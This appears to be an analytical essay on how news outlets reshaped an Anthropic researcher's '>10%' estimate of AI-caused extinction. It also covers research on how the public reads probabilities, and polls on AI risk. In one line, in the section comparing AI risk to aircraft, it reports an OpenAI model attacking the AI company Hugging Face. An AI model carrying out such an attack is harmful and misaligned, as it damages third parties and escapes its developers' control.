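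| Eastern Eye | None | Within the next decade | AI companies', as something they know |
| Leong | None | By 2036 | Coxon's |
| Chen | 10% | By 2030 | Coxon's |
| Newport | None | None | Anthropic's, as a threat |

Changing "over 10%" to "10%" turns a lower limit into a best guess. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* made the figure vaguer by opening with researchers acknowledging a "non-zero" chance, a term that also covers one in a billion. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an international database of AI incidents, omitted the number.

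The deadline changed because "decade" has two meanings. Coxon's "end of the decade" falls in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036. Chen combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline, producing an estimate that neither man had given. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Someone who put the risk at 10% by the end of 2030, and expected the same yearly risk afterwards, would put the ten-year risk at about 22%. Hubinger's estimate for 2030 could be well below 4.4%, since he is worried about systems that don't exist yet.

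Hubinger's wording made it easier to mistake his number for Anthropic's. He wrote "we" when describing the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" when giving the probability. His colleague Samuel Marks posted that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Marks's post is evidence that the worry is common inside AI companies, but not that other employees share Hubinger's estimate. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* and Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* both stated that Anthropic had not officially assigned a 10% probability to extinction.

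Some outlets got Hubinger's job wrong. ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA* (2026) called him Anthropic's head of science, which gives his opinion more authority. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* called him a former employee, which leaves out the most unusual fact in the story. Several researchers had already resigned from AI companies with dramatic warnings, as Fortune (2026) observed, but this time two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with the one who left.

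Maxwell's opening sentence also added a condition, that AI could kill everyone "without proper safeguards". Hubinger had not stated that condition, and it changes what the number means. If Hubinger thought there was a 50% chance that companies would find proper safeguards, and no danger if they did, an overall risk of 10% would mean a 20% risk without safeguards. A reader who took the 10% to be the risk without safeguards would calculate an overall risk of 5%.

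Hubinger's wording also left it unclear whether he meant that AI would kill everyone or only that it would be able to. He almost certainly meant that it would, but his "it" refers back to a sentence containing "could". Several headlines announced a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone, which literally means a 10% chance that it will be able to. That chance must be at least as high as the chance that it actually will. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) put its paraphrase in quotation marks, as if it were Hubinger's own words.

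Verbs also made the estimate sound more certain. Eastern Eye asked why companies could do nothing despite "knowing" the danger, which implies that the danger is real. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* said that Hubinger "conceded" Coxon was right, as if he were reluctantly admitting a fact, when he had volunteered an opinion.

### Alarm, blunder or marketing

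Axios reported that Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, was widely seen as either a disastrous communications mistake or calculated fear marketing. These explanations conflict, because the company would have wanted only the second. Many others took the post simply as a safety warning. "Widely" is the only indication of how common the first two readings were, and no poll seems to have asked people to choose among the three.

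Many people who distrust the leaders of AI companies also worry about extinction. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% of Americans (73 + 74 − 100) must therefore have been in both groups.

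Marketing is a poor explanation for Coxon's post. The argument for it is that a technology able to end humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, so a warning about it also advertises it to investors. Critics quoted by Axios added that regulation could favour the companies that already dominate the industry. Coxon had already written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have gained any of its shares. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if investors took his warning as praise. But in the same thread he accused OpenAI of irresponsibility and suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary.

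Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, so Coxon's lost shares are not evidence of Hubinger's motives. His admission that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence is unlikely to attract cautious investors, though it might appeal to those who care only about how powerful the technology becomes. He is also a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warned about extinction from AI long before Anthropic existed. That makes it more likely that he was stating a long-held belief.

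Anthropic's conduct doesn't clearly support either cynical reading. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* relayed a CNBC report that the company was not immediately available for comment. A planned campaign would probably have had a statement ready, but a company might also be slow to answer questions about a post from the night before. Within about a week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. *Politico*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant about an opinion poll, reports that call. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. Postponing a share sale is costly, so his announcement counts against the idea that, at least at OpenAI, such warnings are only meant to raise prices.

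The estimate could be wrong even if everyone involved was sincere. Journalists often quote Geoffrey Hinton's figure of 10 to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

### Politics and opinion after the posts

Politicians mostly used the posts to promote plans they already had. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development the week before Coxon resigned. Sanders now reminded people of it, and Casar called the situation an emergency and asked Congress for hearings. Representative Lori Trahan urged colleagues to pass a separate AI oversight bill she had introduced with a Republican. In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence. President Trump rejected a ban, saying the United States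 should lead the AI race.

Polls give little sign of a sudden change in public opinion. The best comparison comes from Reuters/Ipsos polls, which had asked the same question since March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society in a poll of 1,277 people that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August. If the August poll was about as large, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.9 percentage points, so the 3-point rise could easily be due to chance. Quinnipiac also found little change since March in the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which stood at 53%.

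Neither question was about extinction, and people could become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about AI today. Hubinger himself thinks the present risk is low. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers about extinction. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. But the rise among liberals could have happened at any time in those three years.

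Public First polled 2,064 Americans for Politico from 13 to 15 September, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results. 17% of respondents thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate one. Kommersant added these figures together and reported in its headline that 63% of Americans believe in the likelihood of an AI apocalypse. This is the same kind of change as those made to Hubinger's post, because someone who sees a moderate risk may still think that humanity will probably survive.

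Support for strict laws was already high. The day after Coxon resigned, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters, most of whom had probably answered before they could have heard of him or of Hubinger's number. When Public First asked a few days later, 48% wanted to pause AI development. The two polls put different proposals to different groups of people, so the drop from 68% doesn't mean that the warnings backfired.

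The most direct evidence of an effect is an Opinium poll of British adults, which LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* published later in September. Almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or used it less because of the warnings, though most of those had only cut down. People are often wrong about why they changed a habit, or whether they changed it at all, so records of actual use would be better evidence. Hubinger's was also only one of many warnings, so we can't tell from the poll how much his percentage contributed.

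### The aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing

The subheading of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* jokingly put the figure slightly below the New York Jets' odds of reaching the 2026 American football playoffs. The joke gives a fair idea of how often something with a 10% chance happens, but not of what humanity could lose. Axios' comparison with a Boeing safety chief's warning about the next generation of aircraft conveys those stakes.

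The aircraft comparison illustrates that people don't judge a risk by its probability alone. Most people would go to a picnic despite a 10% chance of rain, but not if they had a 10% chance of dying on the way. They would also consider the alternative. A patient may accept a 10% chance of dying in an operation if the disease would otherwise kill them, but hardly anyone would accept that risk for a holiday. The comparison is too mild in one respect, because passengers can choose not to fly but nobody can opt out of human extinction. Axios specified the next generation of aircraft, which matches Hubinger's distinction between present models and superintelligence.

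For AI, the effect of keeping the aircraft on the ground is less clear. Coxon and Marks both say that AI companies continue partly because they expect less responsible competitors to do so anyway. In the comparison, another airline would fly the same passengers. Suppose its aircraft had a 15% chance of crashing and the careful airline's had 10%. Passengers would be safer with the careful airline if its refusal to fly had no effect on the other. But if refusing had a probability q of persuading the other airline to stay on the ground too, the remaining risk would be (1 − q) × 15%, which is below 10% whenever q is more than one in three. Much of Coxon's disagreement with his former employer is about how large q is. He is optimistic that companies can coordinate, and he thinks incidents such as an OpenAI model's attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July have made agreements between American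 laboratories more feasible.

The comparison also hides the difference between a frequency and a degree of belief. If one flight in ten crashed, an airline with 100 flights a day would lose about ten aircraft daily, and people could see the risk without an expert's opinion. Hubinger's figure is more like an engineer's 10% suspicion that a new design has a fatal flaw, so that either every flight will crash or none will.

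The two cases are equally dangerous for a passenger deciding whether to board a single flight. If a safe trip is worth 1 unit and a crash is worth −100, boarding has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 in both cases. The passenger should therefore stay at home, even though the 10% for the suspect design came from someone's judgement.

The difference matters once the passenger has options besides boarding or staying at home. Over ten flights, the aircraft that crashes one time in ten has a 65% chance of crashing at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while the risk from the suspect design stays at 10%. An inspection could also reveal the design flaw. If it always finds the flaw and reduces the value of the trip by 0.2 units, inspecting first and flying only if the design is sound has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The same inspection would be useless for an aircraft whose crashes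 were purely random. A degree of belief can therefore be a strong reason to delay and investigate, if the investigation can find the answer. The disagreement about superintelligence is partly about whether any test before release could find it.

A degree of belief can also be badly wrong in a way that a frequency from thousands of flights can't. With the same invented values, flying is worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below about 1% (1 in 101). Suppose a passenger took the chance of a crash to be 3%, the figure that experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave for extinction from AI by 2100. That passenger would refuse to fly, but one who used the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% would board. Someone who thought a crash was a thousand times as bad as a safe trip was good would refuse on either figure.

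## How non-specialists read a percentage

Few people who hear "a 10% chance of extinction" on the news will calculate expected values. They first have to decide what the 10% is a percentage of. Psychologists have studied how people interpret such numbers mainly in weather forecasts, medical risks and elections, so applying their results to AI requires inference, except where researchers have asked about AI directly.

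### Ten percent of what?

A probability for a single event doesn't come with a reference class, so listeners supply their own. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac gave them a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters. He discovered this only after he began telling patients how many out of ten would have a problem, which seemed to make them less anxious.

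In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer and his team asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what "There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. The options were that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third option, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

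About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning, a percentage of days, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. The most popular answer in those cities was 30% of the time, and people there most often rated the correct answer as the worst of the three. One person in Milan called it "most absurd". Both wrong answers imply that it will definitely rain somewhere or at some point.

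People seem to learn little from experience with such forecasts. New York's media had given rain probabilities since 1965 and Amsterdam's since 1975, while the mass media in Milan and Athens gave none. Yet Amsterdam's results looked much like those of the other European cities. The share of their lives that people had spent with these forecasts correlated only weakly (0.2) with choosing the right answer, accounting for about 4% of the variation. Official explanations could also mislead people into thinking the percentage referred to area, as when the Dutch weather institute's website explained a 10 to 30% chance as "almost nowhere".

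The study probably overstates the confusion. "On 30% of the days like tomorrow" is an odd phrase, and someone who knows that it may or may not rain could fail to recognise that idea in it. When asked to explain the forecast in their own words, many people repeated that there was a 3 in 10 chance. The wrong readings also made little difference to what people said they would do. On average, people who chose days said they would take an umbrella at a probability of 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for time and 50.6% for region.

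Some people take a 30% chance of rain to mean that it will rain in 30% of the region. The equivalent mistake for AI is to take a 10% chance that everyone dies to mean that 10% of people will die. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 800 million either way, but someone who made this mistake would think that mass death was certain and that humanity was sure to survive it. A few people in New York and Berlin thought the rain forecast meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. A similar mistake about AI seems easy to make, because news reports often quote surveys of researchers. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 47% of researchers put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, and a listener could easily swap the two percentages.

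The usual remedy is to name the reference class, the group the percentage refers to. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". Nobody can do this for extinction, since there is no group of similar worlds to count. The nearest substitute is an imaginary group, which a young woman in Athens used to explain a 30% chance of rain when she said, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." A 10% chance of extinction from AI could likewise be described as 100 imagined futures, in 10 of which AI kills everyone. That explains what the speaker means, but it may make a personal judgement sound like a count.

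### When 50% means "I don't know"

Surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, often produce an unexpected cluster of answers at exactly 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the cluster to people who use "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. It appeared when people had to come up with a number themselves and disappeared when they chose from a scale with the possible answers marked.

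In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate the chance that they would live or die in the next ten years, then asked whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know. People were more likely to say "don't know" about an answer of 50% than about other answers. Respondents with less education or lower numeracy (the ability to understand and use numbers) more often gave 50% because they didn't know. Answers that people labelled "don't know" also had weaker links with age, illness and visits to specialists, so they contained less information.

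Bruine de Bruin and Carman later ran an experiment with a representative sample of the Dutch population (*Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, 2018). Some people typed a number, while others marked a line running from 0 to 100%. The line led to fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people with low numeracy. But a marked scale may not reduce answers of 50% if it also describes 50% in words, as the form at the Harvard event on AI risk did with "roughly a coin flip".

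People who answer 50% because they have no idea can distort an average. Suppose 80 people out of 100 put the chance of extinction at 5%, and the other 20 have no idea and write 50%. The mean is (80 × 5 + 20 × 50) ÷ 100 = 14%, although nobody holds that view, while the median is still 5%. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) proposed redistributing the excess answers at 50%. If the 20 people would have answered 5% after some thought, redistribution would bring the mean back to 5%.

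These studies are about the numbers people give, but the habit of saying 50% to mean "I don't know" may also affect how people understand others' numbers. Someone with that habit could take an expert's 50% as an admission of not knowing and an expert's 10% as the result of careful work. That would often be a mistake, since experts can be just as unsure of a 10%. The person might then be less alarmed by the 50% than they should be, and take the 10% as more precise than the expert intended. No experiment seems to have tested either possibility with estimates about AI.

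### Percentages, frequencies and "1 in X"

A risk can feel larger or smaller depending on the format it is written in. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) studied this in Britain in the summer of 2020 in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*. In their largest survey, people imagined being told their chance of dying if they caught the virus. Each person saw five risks, from 0.1% to 20%, in one randomly chosen format, and rated them on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk", which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

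| Format | How a 5% risk looks | Average rating compared with the percentage format |
|---|---|---|
| x in 100 | 5 in 100 | About 10 points higher |
| x in 1,000 | 50 in 1,000 | About 13 points higher |
| 1 in x | 1 in 20 | About 30 points higher |

The differences in the table apply to risks of 1% and above. They were smaller at 0.1%, though the order was the same.

People who saw 12% might have just pushed the slider 12% of the way along, which would make percentages seem less alarming than they felt. To check this, Freeman and colleagues had an extra group rate the percentages on an 11-point scale. This group's ratings differed significantly from the slider ratings only for the 20% risk, so the slider doesn't explain the result.

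Part of the pattern fits an error called denominator neglect, which means paying too much attention to how many times something happens and too little to how many chances it had. It can lead people to prefer a 9 in 100 chance of winning to a 1 in 10 chance, according to *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* (Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2020). This would explain why 50 in 1,000 seems worse than 5 in 100. But if denominator neglect were the only cause, 1 in 20 should seem the least worrying, because 1 is the smallest count. People rated it the most worrying by far, so something else must have the opposite effect, and a stronger one. Perhaps "1 in 20" makes people picture themselves as the one.

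The effect of "1 in X" extends beyond Covid-19. A systematic review of research on health numbers, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), lists "1 in X" among the formats that change how people perceive a probability and feel about it. The review found much weaker evidence that numbers in any format change what people do about their health.

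When people had to produce a number themselves, the pattern reversed. Freeman and her team described five people and asked participants to estimate each one's risk of dying from Covid-19. Participants' estimates were highest as percentages, lower out of 100 and lowest out of 1,000. This is consistent with the earlier result, because if 50 in 1,000 feels worse than 5%, people can express the same level of danger with a lower estimate out of 1,000. The college graduates asked about extinction from AI also gave far lower chances as "1 in X" than as percentages. But their medians differed by a factor of 600,000, far more than in the Covid-19 surveys, so the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

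By the same logic, "a one in ten chance of extinction" should alarm people more than "a 10% chance". Hubinger had written ">10%", but Axios used the first form when it compared his estimate to a Boeing safety chief's warning. The change of format may therefore have added to the alarm caused by the image of a crash.

Context can shrink these effects. In another survey, 700 people rated risks written either as percentages or out of 1,000. When they saw only the number, they rated the out-of-1,000 format as riskier at every level. When they could also see the average risks for men of different ages, the difference was significant only for the 1% risk. When they read a short description of the person at risk, the format had no significant overall effect. News reports about extinction rarely offer a comparison that would reduce the effect, so the format could matter more there than in medicine.

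The descriptions sometimes influenced people more than the numbers did. Freeman and her team gave some people deliberately mismatched descriptions and figures, such as a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with diabetes and a heart condition, and a 20% risk for a healthy man of 30. On average, people rated the older man's risk as higher, although the stated figure was 200 times lower. They had good reason to distrust the figures, because people knew by then that Covid-19 was more dangerous for the old. Most people have no such knowledge about superintelligence, but they do have a mental picture of AI. Someone who pictures a chatbot that makes silly mistakes may dismiss a 10% risk, while someone who pictures a machine cleverer than any human may think 1% is too low.

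Stating the chance of survival instead of death may also make a risk seem less serious. People who were shown their chance of surviving Covid-19 were slightly less worried about activities such as eating in a restaurant than people who were shown the equivalent chance of dying (4.61 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale). The difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of planned comparisons. This is weak evidence that "a 90% chance that AI doesn't kill us" would sound milder than "a 10% chance that it does".

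### Numeracy

Many adults struggle to convert between frequencies and percentages. In a US survey, only 24% of people could express a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a car as a percentage. The rest may think that a newspaper reporting a 0.1% risk disagrees with one reporting a 1 in 1,000 risk.

People with higher numeracy tend to see less danger in the same figure. In the Covid-19 surveys, numeracy had a correlation of −0.32 with how risky people thought a stated result was and −0.21 with how much it would worry them, which corresponds to about 10% and 4% of the variation. The gap between more and less numerate people narrowed as the risks grew. Someone who finds decimals confusing may notice only that death is possible, and not that 0.1% is a small chance.

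Differences in how people read a percentage could affect their decisions. Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Fracture Probability*, reviews an international survey that asked women with osteoporosis or at risk of a fracture how high their fracture risk would have to be before they would accept medication. The median was 5% for women with lower numeracy and 10% for those with higher numeracy. A typical woman with lower numeracy would therefore accept medication if told her risk was 7%, while one with higher numeracy would not.

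If people read extinction estimates the same way, numeracy should matter less for Hubinger's 10% than for a smaller figure such as the superforecasters' 0.38%. A numerate listener may find 0.38% reassuring, while a less numerate one may hear only that expert forecasters think AI could kill everyone. This is a guess, partly because the women were deciding about a treatment available to them, and people hearing about AI risk have no comparable treatment to choose.

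Pollsters could also mistake confusion for fear. People with low numeracy are more likely to see a stated risk as high and to write 50% when they don't know. Either tendency could produce a high average estimate of the chance of extinction among them. Asking how worried they are, as well as how likely they think extinction is, would help distinguish the two.

### Severity and dread

People also respond to how bad an outcome would be, sometimes with little regard for how likely it is. In *Too Worried to Judge*, Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau (2018) told 143 psychology students in Barcelona that 4 in 100 women over 50 have breast cancer and 20 in 100 women over 40 have hypertension, or high blood pressure.

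The students also learned how breast cancer relates to the result of a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and how hypertension relates to a salty diet. Of every 100 women over 50, 3 with cancer and 12 without it would get a positive mammogram, so a woman with a positive result has a 3 in 15, or 20%, chance of having cancer. Likewise, 12 women with hypertension and 24 without it eat a lot of salt, so a woman with that diet has a 12 in 36, or 33%, chance of having hypertension. Before seeing any of these figures, the students had rated how severe each disease was and how inconvenient a mammogram or a low-salt diet would be. Afterwards they rated how worrying the information was, how likely a friend or relative was to have the disease, and how strongly they would recommend the mammogram or the low-salt diet to that person. All the ratings ran from 1 to 8.

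| Average rating from 1 to 8 | Breast cancer | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the disease | 7.20 | 5.89 |
| Worry about the information | 5.14 | 4.83 |
| Chance that the friend has it | 2.64 | 3.50 |
| Chance after a positive mammogram, or with a salty diet | 4.14 | 5.03 |
| Strength of recommendation | 7.34 | 5.60 |

The students understood that cancer was less likely than hypertension, but recommended action against it more strongly. Severity and worry best explained their recommendations about cancer. For hypertension, the best explanation combined severity with the estimated chance of having the disease. The students thought a mammogram and a low-salt diet were about equally inconvenient, so convenience can't explain the difference. However, they may have believed that mammograms save more lives than a low-salt diet does. A fairer test would vary the probability of one disease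 and keep everything else the same.

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. When the threat was losing $20 instead, the medians were $1 and $18. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such insensitivity to the odds "probability neglect". People who show it focus on whether the outcome they dread could happen and give little weight to how likely it is.

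Worry about Covid-19 depended only slightly on the odds. Freeman and her team asked people to imagine receiving a result that gave their chance of dying, then rate how worried they would be about seven activities, from shopping in a busy supermarket to visiting a nursing home. Those who saw a 20% chance averaged 5.23 on a seven-point scale, and those who saw 0.01% averaged 4.52. The risk was 2,000 times as high in the first group, but worry was only 0.71 points higher. Ignoring the odds doesn't fully explain the small difference, because the question covered passing on the virus as well as catching it, and a visitor with a tiny risk of dying could still infect people in a nursing home.

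Under probability neglect, people's fear hardly responds to the odds, so the way the odds are written shouldn't affect it much, even if it changes how large the risk seems. One of the Covid-19 experiments fits this. People who saw a risk of 120 in 1,000 rated it 43 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 for those who saw 12%. Their worry was slightly higher, at 4.32 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale, but that difference could have been due to chance. Writing "one in ten" instead of "10%" may therefore make extinction seem more likely without making people much more afraid of it.

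Severity can also raise people's estimates of probability. Colomé and her co-authors describe earlier research in which people gave higher estimates when the consequences were worse, apparently because underestimating a serious danger does more harm than overestimating it. The earlier researchers expected this only when people could act on their estimate. Most listeners can do little about superintelligence, so they may have less reason to inflate the chance of extinction than a patient has to inflate the chance of cancer.

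If probability neglect applies to extinction, lowering an estimate from 10% to 1% would calm hardly anyone, and raising it to 50% would frighten few people who weren't already frightened. But the death of everyone may be too abstract to cause the same kind of dread as an electric shock or a tumour, which people can easily imagine.

### Election forecasts

Election forecasts are the closest tested parallel to a probability of extinction, because each election happens only once. People also easily confuse the share of votes a candidate is expected to get with the candidate's chance of winning.

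Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote in a two-way race, and the typical error of such forecasts (the standard deviation) is 2 percentage points. The candidate is then one standard deviation above the 50% needed to win, which gives an 84% chance of victory if the errors follow a bell curve. The opponent, with an expected 48% of the vote, has a 16% chance. An expected share of 47.4% would give a 10% chance. Anyone who mistakes these chances for vote shares will think a close race is a landslide.

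In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) told Americans about an invented Senate race and randomly showed them projected vote shares, a chance of winning or both. People who saw a chance of winning were more certain that the leading candidate would win, and many confused the two numbers. In a second experiment, people played an election game for real money and had to pay to vote. They voted less when the chance of winning made the result look settled, while projected vote shares had no clear effect.

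Greater certainty may be justified. A candidate with 52% in the example has an 84% chance of winning, and people who see only the vote share may think the race is closer than it is. The game also leaves out most reasons for voting, such as habit, duty and other contests on the ballot, so it can't show how many people a forecast would keep at home. Westwood and his co-authors found that Americans who expected a decisive result in 2016 were less likely to report voting. But people who care little about politics might both misjudge a race and stay at home, whatever forecasts they had seen.

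The experiments still suggest that people treat a high probability as close to certainty. If so, they should also treat a low probability as close to impossibility. Before the 2016 election, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning, slightly more than the chance of two coins both landing heads, and many people were astonished when he won. Someone who interprets estimates of extinction risk the same way would take a 10% chance to mean that extinction won't happen.

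People may round a 10% chance of extinction down to nothing. Probability neglect predicts instead that it will frighten them almost as much as a far higher figure. Both could be true of the same person, who might expect humanity to survive and still feel afraid. Researchers could test this by telling random groups that experts put the chance of extinction at 1%, 10% or 50%, then asking each group what they expect to happen and how worried they are. Worry should be low at 1% and 10% and much higher at 50% if people round small chances down to nothing, but about equally high in all three groups if they neglect probability.

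## What people do with an extinction estimate

Most American voters who think AI is likely to end humanity do not treat it as a leading political issue. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of respondents put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

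That leaves 2% of voters who did both. So only about 7% of the people who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27) ranked AI highly, compared with 6% of all voters. Because of rounding, the true figure could be from about 4% to 11%, but even at 11%, nearly nine in ten put two other issues first. It would still be too strong to say they don't care about AI, since voters had only two choices and may have put AI third.

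An extinction estimate could change people's own probability estimates, how much they worry, how highly they rank the issue, or which policies they support. One of these can change without the others. For example, most people support fire regulations without worrying much about fires, and few would name fire safety as their top political issue.

### Why so few voters rank AI highly

Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022 showed that the change would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. AI disasters short of extinction might change opinion in the same way.

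Another explanation is that people don't hold these beliefs firmly. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of the danger, found that many people gave a probability of extinction, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as a threat to humanity. It prefers to ask people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share of Americans who named AI without prompting rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in the latest of its four surveys.

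People may also feel helpless. In Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans how much different groups could reduce the risk of extinction from any cause. On a scale from 1 to 7, governments averaged 5.78 and typical citizens 3.04. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to worry every day but good reason to want the government to act, so helplessness explains a lack of worry better than it explains a low ranking among political issues.

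People may expect any catastrophe to be decades away, which could explain both. When Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 Americans in April 2023, it estimated that 9% of US adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Someone who expects disaster in the 2070s may reasonably vote on current concerns such as rent. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives some direct evidence. Many respondents who rejected the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction wrote that AI was not yet a threat, or that other dangers were more imminent.

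### An argument about music

If people hold their estimates loosely, weak arguments should be able to change them. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal surveys in which AI Impacts tried this with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest survey. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave their probability again.

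Ten of the eleven arguments were about the dangers of AI, and the other was a control. AI Impacts introduced the control, like the rest, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked third from the bottom at raising people's probability estimates, but some of the real arguments did no better.

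People's first estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%. After reading an argument, 20% of people in the largest survey (about 100) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% kept it the same. If those 175 people had each tossed a coin to decide whether to go up or down, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time. For the ten real arguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

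Individual answers were often hard to understand. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Some changes probably had nothing to do with belief, because people who answered with a slider had trouble putting it back in the same place. The survey is also a poor way to compare the eleven arguments. If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, only about 45 read each argument, so a few erratic respondents could have moved the music argument several places in the ranking.

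Counterarguments had a clearer effect. In the first small survey, AI Impacts printed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. Increases became more common after AI Impacts removed the objections. A news article that follows a warning with a sceptic's reply might leave some readers less worried than before, but a survey of 40 people is too small to establish this.

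### The Harvard event

The audience at the Harvard University event in March 2026 changed its answers much more consistently. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens everyone's lives. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 of about 180 attendees completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each range.

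The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was, because a median based on ranges can only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose by 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The share who changed their answer (39%) was close to the 35% in the AI Impacts survey, but far more of them moved in the same direction. If each of the 35 people had been equally likely to move up or down, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 29 to 6 would be about 1 in 8,500.

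The largest changes came from people who had heard little about the subject. Nine of those 15 people raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers may have learned more, but they may also have known fewer objections to what they heard.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the rise, but the survey can't show what caused it. There was no control group, such as a similar audience that answered twice and heard a talk on something else in between. The forms were anonymous, which reduces but doesn't remove the pressure to agree with a speaker. Another 40 people completed only the first form. If people Soares didn't convince were more likely to leave early or ignore the second form, the results from the remaining 89 would overstate how persuasive he was.

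Other people might also react quite differently, because this audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death. Soares and Kestin wrote the report, so the speaker helped evaluate his own talk. They acknowledge most of these limits, but not the last one.

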